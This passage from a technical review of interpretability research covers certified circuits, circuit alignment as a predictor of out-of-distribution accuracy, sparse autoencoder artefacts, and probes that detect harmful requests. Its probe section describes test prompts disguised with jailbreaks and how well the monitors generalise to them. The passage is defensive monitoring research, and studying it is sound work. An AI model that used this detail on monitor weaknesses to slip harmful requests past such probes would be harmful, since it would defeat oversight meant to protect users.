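They add a statistical margin because 1,000 runs only estimate the true shares. The final circuit contains only the components the method keeps, so abstaining on a component also removes it.

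The guarantee comes from the random deletions. Suppose someone replaces $r$ of the examples. In some runs the method deletes all $r$ of them anyway, which happens with probability $p^r$, and the replacement makes no difference to those runs. The share of runs that select a given component can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. If the share was above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12$. Solving for $r$ gives the radius, the number of changed examples that the guarantee covers:

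$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

The same argument works for added or deleted examples. For images, Anani and colleagues used $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, so the radius is $\lfloor\log 0.55/\log 0.6\rfloor=\lfloor 1.17\rfloor=1$. The guarantee covers one changed image out of the 50 they used for each class.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Anani and colleagues state that the circuit stays the same after any change within the radius, but their proof only shows that a majority of runs still select each kept component. For example, the search might select a channel in 96% of runs before a new image is added that prevents its selection whenever the image is present. The image survives deletion in 40% of runs, so the channel's share falls to about 58%. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so the method would now abstain and the circuit would lose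 the channel. A component on which the method had abstained could likewise enter the circuit. The proof does rule out a component going directly from kept to rejected, or the reverse.

Setting $p=0.99$ gave much larger radii on language tasks, up to 59 of 100 prompts. Each run then keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. Of the runs that a change to 59 prompts would not affect, about two thirds contain no prompts. A radius of 59 therefore depends largely on what the search returns when given no prompts, and is poor evidence that the circuit reflects the task.

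### Accuracy and size of the certified circuits

For the image tests, Anani and colleagues used ResNet-101, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They looked for a separate circuit for each of 100 classes, such as African crocodile. They chose each circuit's components from 3,840 channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The ordinary search used gradients to score each channel's relevance to the class and kept the highest-scoring share. To test a circuit, they set all channels outside it to zero.

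They also tested the circuits on four shifted datasets. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs collected because classifiers get them wrong. OOD-CV shows objects in unusual settings, poses or weather, and ImageNet-C adds blur. ImageNet-O contains objects from outside the 1,000 classes, so it is unclear what counts as a correct answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the share of channels in the circuit in brackets.

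| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 (70%) | 95 (34%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7 | 60 (40%) | 94 (34%) |
| OOD-CV | 20 | 73 (40%) | 93 (27%) |
| ImageNet-C | 57 | 72 (70%) | 92 (42%) |
| ImageNet-O | 81 | 93 (70%) | 98 (42%) |

The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate on every dataset, but the first row uses the same images as the search. For both methods, Anani and colleagues also report the circuit size that was most accurate on each dataset. Choosing the size this way requires labelled images from the new distribution.

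The language tests used GPT-2 Small, whose components were 32,491 edges. For the shifted versions, Anani and colleagues added distracting text to the prompts.

| Task | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100 | 100 (30%) | 100 (12.9%) |
| IOI-Hard | 100 | 100 (20%) | 100 (12.5%) |
| Greater-Than | 100 | 100 (4%) | 100 (1.0%) |
| IOI, shifted | 98 | 99 (80%) | 100 (48.7%) |
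| IOI-Hard, shifted | 79 | 85 (30%) | 91 (29.7%) |
| Greater-Than, shifted | 100 | 100 (4%) | 100 (0.8%) |

Here the certified circuits improved mainly by being smaller. But each row shows the best result from nine combinations of $p$ and $\tau$, which gave the certified circuits more chances to do well. Most of them are still far too large to read. The certified IOI circuit has about 4,200 edges, and only the Greater-Than circuits, with roughly 300, come near a size a person could check by hand.

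### When a circuit beats its network

On ImageNet-A, the full network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues conclude that certification finds the parts of the network that represent the concept and removes spurious ones. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would have scored 100%.

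Pruning could easily push a circuit in that direction. Suppose the full network scores a photograph of a crocodile beside a log as 3 for crocodile and 5 for log, so it outputs "log". The search keeps channels that matter for crocodile images and drops many that support other classes. If that lowers the log score to 1, the circuit outputs "crocodile", and it might well do the same for a log with no crocodile.

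Some of the paper's other results fit this explanation. Anani and colleagues note that accuracy falls again when circuits get large, because the added channels support competing classes. The advantage on ImageNet-A also depends on how the search scores channels. The certified circuits reached 94% with the gradient-based relevance score but only 36% with average activation. For a vision transformer, the certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about 2 points on any dataset.

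None of the experiments, including those in the appendices, runs the obvious check of counting how often the crocodile circuit predicts "crocodile" on images of other classes. The appendices cover other scoring methods, random seeds, larger radii and a simple majority vote. The certified circuits beat the majority vote, so the strict threshold matters as well as the averaging. But that comparison uses the same test, and a stricter threshold might make a circuit more biased towards its class.

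Even if the circuits passed such a check, they would not be faithful on ImageNet-A because, like the simplified copies that generalised better than their originals, they are more accurate than the network they are meant to explain. If a circuit is right on 94% of images and the network is right on 7%, they must disagree on at least 87% of the images. The ordinary circuits have the same problem, with an accuracy gap of at least 53 points.

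Anani and colleagues also inspected the channels that certification removed from the circuit for digital watches. Many responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. The researchers treat these channels as spurious, and they are spurious for the purpose of building a better watch detector. But if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful explanation has to include these channels, because they would account for its mistakes on a watch lying on a table.

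This objection applies less to the language results, because the right answer differs between prompts and a circuit that always gave the same answer would fail. On the three familiar tasks, the circuit and the model are both always right, so they agree on every prompt. On the shifted version of IOI-Hard, they disagree on at least 12% of prompts, because the circuit is again right on some prompts that the model gets wrong.

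A stable circuit is not necessarily a good explanation, since a search that ignored its examples and always returned the same ten channels would be perfectly stable. Anani and colleagues report that repeating their procedure with different random deletions gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.97, but all the repetitions used the same images, so this only shows that 1,000 runs are enough for a consistent result. Their comparison of circuits found separately on ImageNet and on the shifted datasets is more informative. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, especially on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV, which suggests that the method selects components that depend less on the choice of images.

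Hadad and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee, which concerns faithfulness directly. They prove that a fixed circuit continues to match the network under small changes to the input. So far their method works only for small networks and simple image datasets.

### Can circuit similarity predict accuracy on new data?

Changes in circuits may be useful even if no single circuit is a reliable explanation. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared the circuits a model uses on different kinds of familiar images. They asked whether models whose circuits are more similar across these kinds are also more accurate on an unfamiliar kind.

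One of their benchmarks, PACS, has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained each model on three of these domains and measured its accuracy on the fourth. They then extracted a circuit for each class in each training domain. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class $i$ in one domain and the circuit for class $j$ in another. It depends on how many small patterns of connections the two circuits have in common. With $c$ classes, the circuit alignment score is

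$$\frac1c\sum_i S_{ii}-\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}S_{ij}.$$

The score is high if each class keeps its circuit across domains and different classes have different circuits. Suppose the dog circuits for photographs and cartoons have a similarity of 0.9, the guitar circuits have a similarity of 0.8, and the two dog–guitar comparisons give 0.3 and 0.1. The score is the average similarity within classes minus the average between classes, or $0.85-0.20=0.65$. Without the subtraction, a model that used one circuit for everything would look perfectly robust.

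Banerjee and colleagues tested 48 models, which combined four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation. They also used two larger benchmarks, Office-Home with 65 classes and DomainNet with 345. The table shows how well each predictor's ranking of the models matched their ranking by accuracy in the new domain, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
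|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit alignment | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between models on unlabelled images from the new domain | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Similarity of activations across domains (CKA) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Held-out accuracy is the fairest comparison for circuit alignment because it also needs only images from the training domains, though it takes much less compute. Circuit alignment was clearly better on all three benchmarks. A circuit-based method that uses data from new domains did better than circuit alignment on PACS, with 0.98 against 0.91 when both ranked only vision transformers, but worse on the other two benchmarks.

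Some of the figures should be read with caution. The separate results for DomainNet's six domains average 0.76, not 0.79. The correlation also depends on how many neurons per layer the circuit keeps. On PACS it was 0.71 with 5 neurons and peaked at 0.88 with 30, the setting used for the main result. Banerjee and colleagues describe a way to choose this number without using the new domain, which is to add neurons until the circuit's accuracy levels off. This method gives a similar range.

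The paper describes the score as a prediction from a model's weights alone, but extracting the circuits takes labelled images from several domains. It also includes a proof that the ranking becomes reliable as the number of domains grows, but the proof assumes that models with higher accuracy across domains also have higher average alignment, which is the claim in question. The experiments support this assumption for the models tested, but the benchmarks provide only three or five training domains at a time.

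Instability under resampling could have invalidated the measure, so Banerjee and colleagues estimated how much of the difference between circuits comes from resampling alone. On PACS, circuits from separate samples of the same domain differed by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.50 for circuits from different domains. On the larger benchmarks, both figures were slightly higher and the gap between them was about the same. Most of the difference between domains is therefore not sampling noise. The figures measure similarity in patterns of connections rather than identical edges, so they are not comparable with the overlaps that Méloux and colleagues found.

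The training method affected both alignment and accuracy. Models trained with IRM usually scored highest on both, although IRM did poorly on the tabular tasks that Reddy and colleagues tested. A score that only identified the training method could therefore predict accuracy fairly well. However, Banerjee and colleagues report correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 between alignment and accuracy among models trained with the same method, so alignment must capture more than the choice of method.

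A circuit doesn't have to be faithful to help researchers choose between models. Banerjee and colleagues froze a pretrained network, inserted small trainable modules into three of its later layers, and built the circuits from neurons in those modules, plus attention heads for the vision transformer. Such a circuit leaves out most of the network's computation, and they did not test how well it reproduces the model's errors. A low score is a sign that a model may fail on new data, but it doesn't show which images the model will fail on.

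## What a sparsity penalty adds to the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns new parts, called latents, whereas pruning keeps a subset of the parts a model already has. Researchers have studied the artefacts that sparsity causes in SAEs in detail, and the best-known one can be derived in a short calculation.

### Why a latent for "starts with S" stays silent on "snake"

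Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as perpendicular unit vectors, $f_S$ and $f_{\text{snake}}$. The activation is $f_S$ on the word "sun" and $f_S+f_{\text{snake}}$ on "snake". The obvious SAE has one latent for each direction, and both latents fire with strength 1 on "snake".

In another SAE, the snake latent has the combined direction $f_S+f_{\text{snake}}$. The S latent computes $\mathrm{ReLU}((f_S-f_{\text{snake}})\cdot a)$, which is 1 on "sun" but $1-1=0$ on "snake". With a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$ per unit of activation, the two SAEs compare as follows on "snake".

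| SAE | S latent | Snake latent | Reconstruction error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Combined direction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

On "sun" the two SAEs behave identically, so the second has the lower loss overall. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They also analysed partial absorption, in which the snake latent carries only a share $\delta$ of $f_S$. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the total activation on "snake" is $2-\delta$, so the penalty always falls as absorption increases. Many SAEs keep each latent's direction at length 1. With full absorption, the snake latent must then fire at $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption. Absorption also helps an SAE with a fixed number of active latents, because it frees one of them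 to represent something else.

Absorption can cause two kinds of error on new data. If "snake" makes up 1% of the S-words in ordinary text and is the only absorbed word, the S latent detects 99% of S-words. In a text about reptiles where "snake" makes up 30% of them, it detects only 70%. The second kind of error occurs when the snake feature appears without the S feature. If the snake latent also responds to "cobra", the SAE reconstructs $f_S+f_{\text{snake}}$, which wrongly includes the S feature. The SAE with separate features makes neither error, but training on ordinary text doesn't favour it.

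A few exceptions in the training data help only partly. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent then fired at 0.67, rather than 0 or 1, when both features were present. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features never occur apart, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The two thermometers that always agreed in training present the same problem.

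### Absorption in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell that word. A different latent fired on "short" and its variants. Its direction was about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that feature.

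To check whether the model used this information, they prompted it for the first letter of "short" and ablated one latent at a time. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer, and that effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction before ablating it. This is good evidence of absorption, because it shows that the model relied on the "starts with S" feature even though the latent named after it was inactive.

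They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents or with fewer active at once. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases in which the main latents were completely inactive and a single other latent dominated. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extended the measure to partial absorption and to cases in which several latents share the feature. First letters are convenient for such tests because the right answer is known for every word. It is much less clear how often absorption affects concepts such as deception, for which the right answer is harder to establish.

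### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to discourage absorption. They arranged the latents in nested groups, each containing all the smaller ones. Each group has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents, and the loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions.

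Suppose the S latent in the example is in the first group and the snake latent is in a later one. If the S latent fires on "snake", the first group's reconstruction lacks only $f_{\text{snake}}$, and its squared error is 1. If the S latent does not fire, the reconstruction lacks both features, and the error is 2. Not firing now adds 1 to the squared error and reduces the penalty by only 0.1, so the loss is lower if the S latent fires.

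In a toy model with a hierarchy of features, the nested SAE recovered the true features while an ordinary SAE showed absorption. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents on average, nesting greatly reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse. Nesting protects against absorption only if the general feature is in an earlier group than the specific one, because absorption within a group can still lower the loss. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that repeated training runs find the same useful features.

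### Too few active latents

Researchers usually treat the choice of L0, the average number of active latents, as a trade-off, since a lower L0 gives a simpler description but a larger reconstruction error. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, which is the average number of features the model has active at once. Below that value, an SAE can reduce its error by learning the wrong features.

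For example, suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1. Both are present on 40% of inputs, only A on 10%, only B on 10%, and neither on 40%. An SAE that can use only one latent per input could learn the true directions, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, or the mixed directions $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$.

| Squared error | True directions | Mixed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Input with both features | 1 | 0.04 |
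| Input with one feature | 0 | 0.36 |
| Average on the training data | 0.40 | 0.088 |
| Average if A and B each occur alone on 30% of inputs and never together | 0 | 0.216 |

The mixed directions reconstruct the training data far better than the true directions because A and B usually occur together there. When A and B no longer usually do, the true directions give the better reconstruction. A researcher who chose between the two SAEs by reconstruction error on familiar data would therefore pick the one that does worse on the new data. With two latents allowed, the true directions would have no error.

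Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. When they limited the SAE to 5 active latents (an L0 of 5), the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that held the true features. They also proved that below the correct L0, small changes to the true features can always reduce the error, so training moves away from those features even if it starts with them. The SAE learned every feature correctly at an L0 of 11. At 18 it mixed some features but still got many right, whereas at 5 every latent was affected.

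When two features rarely occur together, the latent for each also includes a negative amount of the other. In their example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature. Amplifying this latent to steer a model could push the model's activations in a direction that never occurs in normal text.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so they used indirect measures. Mixing makes the latents' directions overlap more, and in the toy model this overlap was smallest at the correct L0. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and varied L0. In both models, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers that read a few latents also worked best around that L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

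This supports the claim that many SAEs are too sparse, but it doesn't show that an L0 of 200 is correct. In one of the Gemma layers, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. In earlier tests on Gemma, Chanin and colleagues found that single latents detected first letters best at a lower L0, from 25 to 100 depending on the layer. They warned against inferring an optimal L0 from those results, which varied from letter to letter.

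Setting L0 correctly may not be enough to recover the true features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 artificial features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and set L0 to 20. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs, including the nested one, recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input, recovered 43%. This test was harder than the one with 50 features, which were all perpendicular. Nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent, so the missing ones could matter most on new data where rare features become common.

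### Latents that are active on much of the text

Some latents fire on a large share of all words, despite the sparsity objective. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these dense latents are just an artifact of training. They took the model's activations, removed the directions that the dense latents spanned, and trained new SAEs on what was left. This suppressed new dense latents, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the model rather than a quirk of training.

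Many dense latents came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. An SAE would need such a pair to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a latent cannot be negative. Other dense latents tracked a word's position in the text or its part of speech, or affected how certain the model was about the next word. A researcher who discarded every dense latent as noise would lose this information. Some of what a model represents is relevant to almost every word, which is a reason not to judge SAEs by how rarely their latents fire.

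### SAEs trained on random networks

An SAE could also find readable features that the model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations as usual. In one version they kept the trained word embeddings, and in another they randomised those too.

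To score each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model used examples to describe what activates the latent. It then had to use the description to recognise other examples in which the right words were marked. The curves for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest Pythia model, but the random networks scored noticeably lower for the smallest. In a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random embedding, scores were close to chance.

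The control suggests that the readable features come from individual words in the input. A random network still turns each word into a fairly consistent pattern of activations, and most words are rare, so an SAE can learn a latent for a single word. In one random network, a latent fired on "small", so its activity was easy to describe and predict. Such a latent correctly describes the random network, but it shows no learned computation.

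Heap and colleagues could tell trained networks from random ones by how many different words activated each latent. In trained networks this number increased in later layers, and some latents responded to many different words but still had accurate descriptions. In random networks, latents usually responded to one or a few words in every layer. The result is therefore a criticism of the average score, and they say that SAEs may still capture more from trained models.

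*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared SAEs trained on SmolLM2-135M with SAEs trained the same way on a random copy of it, which served as a control. The latents' directions covered the activation space more unevenly for the trained model in all ten layers, and the measure of unevenness stayed near its minimum for the random copy. This comparison covers only one pair of models.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but restricted the SAE. In their mildest version, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on standard tests.

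| Test | Restricted SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying text from one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The restriction still lets these latents learn a lot. Among 73,728 evenly spread random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to any given feature would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it. Training under the restriction can raise that to about 0.67. When the directions could not move at all, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. The experiment does show, however, that these tests barely distinguish well-aligned latents from poorly aligned ones. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present it as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against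 using them.

### The same data with a different random seed

If an SAE recovered the features a model really uses, retraining it from different random weights should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order. They matched each latent in one SAE to a latent in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both their encoder and decoder directions. The share was 30% for an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others.

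The unshared latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but many were still easy to describe. Being easy to describe is therefore weak evidence that a latent would appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises researchers to report both the reconstruction error and how many features recur across seeds.

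In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which features recur across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. They compared only the latents' decoder directions and allowed several latents to match the same one. The table also includes designs they tested separately, such as JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each latent.

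| SAE design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute activations | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

More training at first reduced the share of unstable features, but in the main setting that share levelled off at about 8%. Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) made the features less reproducible, as Paulo and Belrose had also found. This complicates the advice to raise L0, since one might expect features to be more similar across runs as L0 approaches a correct value. It also means that a stricter sparsity limit is not obviously the reason features differ between seeds.

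The unstable latents mattered less than one would expect from their number. They fired less often than stable ones, and removing four times as many of them still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Their directions also lay in a similar region of the activation space from run to run, which the SAEs seem to have divided differently each time. In an artificial example, 20 features that shared a two-dimensional plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while features outside it almost always reappeared.

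Measuring reproducibility can reveal a problem that interpretability scores don't show. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had high interpretability scores. They also pooled latents from several runs and built a new SAE from the most reproducible ones. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

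Even a latent that recurs in every run can be misleading. The penalty on absolute activations gave the most reproducible latents, but it is also lower when the "starts with S" latent stays inactive on "snake". Because this penalty encourages absorption whatever the random seed, several runs could produce a latent with the same gaps. To find those gaps, researchers need test inputs on which the general feature appears with many different specific ones.

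## Detecting harmful requests: a few sparse features against a dense probe

Researchers can also judge SAE latents by using them for a practical task and comparing the results with those of a simpler method. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training classifiers to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations. They tested whether a classifier that reads a few latents would work better on unfamiliar prompts than a dense linear probe. The dense probe did better, and partly because of this result, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

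### Why a sparse probe might generalise better

A dense probe has a weight for each of the activations' thousands of dimensions, so it can pick up many faint cues that accompany harmful requests in the training data but not elsewhere. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would have one or a few latents for each. A probe restricted to a few latents would then have to rely on those concepts.

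They expected the SAE latents to help only out of distribution, if at all. On familiar data, a dense probe has the advantage of learning its direction from the labels, which the SAE doesn't use to learn its latents.

### The design

The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The out-of-distribution test used prompts from other datasets, including harmless prompts that sound harmful.

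They also disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a model's safety training, and kept the label "harmful" whether or not the model complied. They made other prompts harmless by placing the harmful text inside an innocent task, such as counting its words. The training data contained four kinds of jailbreak and two kinds of innocent task, and the out-of-distribution test used two new kinds of each. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same distribution and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

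One method for building the sparse probes took the latents whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts. The other used a lasso-style penalty to select latents, then refitted the weights without the penalty. The two methods gave similar results.

### The results

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution, so it ranked nearly every harmful prompt above nearly every harmless one. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on the validation set, but they were distinctly worse out of distribution. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

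One possible cause of the gap between the SAEs and the dense probe was the SAEs' training data, which was ordinary text and contained none of the model's replies to users. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed about half the gap, and the best single latent then came close to the dense probe in some cases. Training new SAEs entirely on chats worked no better, and neither did adding the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data.

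### What the reconstruction loses

A sparse probe could fail because it uses too few latents, or because the SAE lost information that no choice of latents can recover. To test the second possibility, Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which combines all the active latents. The table shows how much lower this probe scored than one trained on the original activations.

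| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times larger on the new prompts than on the familiar test prompts. At an AUC of 0.95, the probe misorders about one pair of prompts in 20, compared with one in 1,000 at an AUC of 0.999. Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of this loss.

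Like Friedman and colleagues' low-rank copies, the SAE may have kept a strong direction that tracks wording and lost a weak one that tracks intent. A probe on the reconstruction would then do well until a jailbreak changed the wording. The experiment doesn't show that this happened. The SAE might instead reconstruct all unfamiliar prompts poorly, as expected from Lim and colleagues' account of fixed dictionaries. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example in which SAEs fail to reconstruct a new combination of familiar features. Either way, a test on familiar data would have missed nearly all of the loss.

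### Question marks and brackets

In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the final comparison.

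The dense probe benefited from this cleaning, which complicates the result. With the cues left in, the probe would presumably have learned them and generalised less well. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt they would have noticed the question marks using only dense probes.

The episode also shows a weakness in the original hypothesis. Restricting a probe to a few latents stops it from fitting noise, but with thousands of examples neither kind of probe fitted much noise. The restriction doesn't favour intent over punctuation if both predict the label in training. It may even favour punctuation, since an SAE is more likely to have a single clean latent for question marks than for harmful intent.

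### A test on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might be a bad concept for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication, but it covers far more tasks.

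They looked for conditions in which a sparse probe might help:

- Scarce data, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Unbalanced classes, with 5% to 95% of examples in the positive class.
- Wrong labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Changed inputs, on eight datasets where the test prompts were, for example, in another language or about cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

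For the first two conditions, they tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would help an analyst who always chose the method with the best validation score. On average, the probes added no meaningful gain. For the other two, validation data would have been misleading, so they compared an SAE probe directly with a dense logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better with wrong labels and often worse on changed inputs.

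One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French translations of them. Its description was "mentions of living rooms", yet it did not fire on the French phrase at all. As with absorption, the description did not indicate where the latent would fail to fire.

Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and their vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a latent that fires on bad grammar agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did, so the latent seemed to do better than the labels. But the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones.

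SAE probes beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of datasets when all probes read the last token. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, but fell to 8.7% once Kantamneni and colleagues added to the comparison a dense probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Part of the apparent benefit of latents therefore came from reading more of the prompt.

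This may also explain a more favourable result from OpenAI. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that SAE probes on a version of GPT-4o detected harassment and violence in text better than dense probes did. The SAE probes used activations from the whole passage, while the main dense probes used only those from its last token. Even so, in two of four tests on new languages or formats, the SAE probes generalised worse than dense probes with the same accuracy on familiar data.

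### Questions without an answer

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations show when a question can't be answered from the text provided. They searched for latents and trained dense probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. On held-out SQuAD questions, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and the dense probe about 90%.

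Other test sets used different kinds of question. One had equations with an undefined variable, and another had questions about the age of a named person, who was either a celebrity or unknown. In the later of the two layers tested, both kinds of probe did well on the equations. On the celebrity questions, a few of the latents did considerably better than the dense probe, which did badly. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. In the earlier layer, the dense probe and most of the latents failed on the celebrity questions.

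These successes are hard to use in practice, because Heindrich and colleagues tested several of the top latents, and someone without labels from the new domain couldn't have known which would transfer. Combining latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent elsewhere. When they searched the new datasets directly, they found good latents for three of them in the earlier layer, but not the same latents that the SQuAD search had selected. The SAE therefore contained useful features for individual domains, but the usual search could not find a single feature for "unanswerable" that worked across them.

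### Photographs, sketches and paintings

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, report that SAE features improve out-of-distribution generalisation. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs, using either an image model's own output or an SAE's latents, and tested them on other kinds of image. The table gives their accuracy in percent for two image models, DINOv2 and CLIP.

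| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2, latents | CLIP | CLIP, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Photographs chosen to be hard | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other art | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |

The latents improved accuracy on three of the four new datasets for DINOv2 and on two for CLIP. However, DINOv2's large drop on artworks outweighed its gains, so its average accuracy on the four fell from 67.6% to 66.7%. CLIP's average fell from 55.8% to 55.4%. With a third model, a ResNet, the latents did worse on every dataset.

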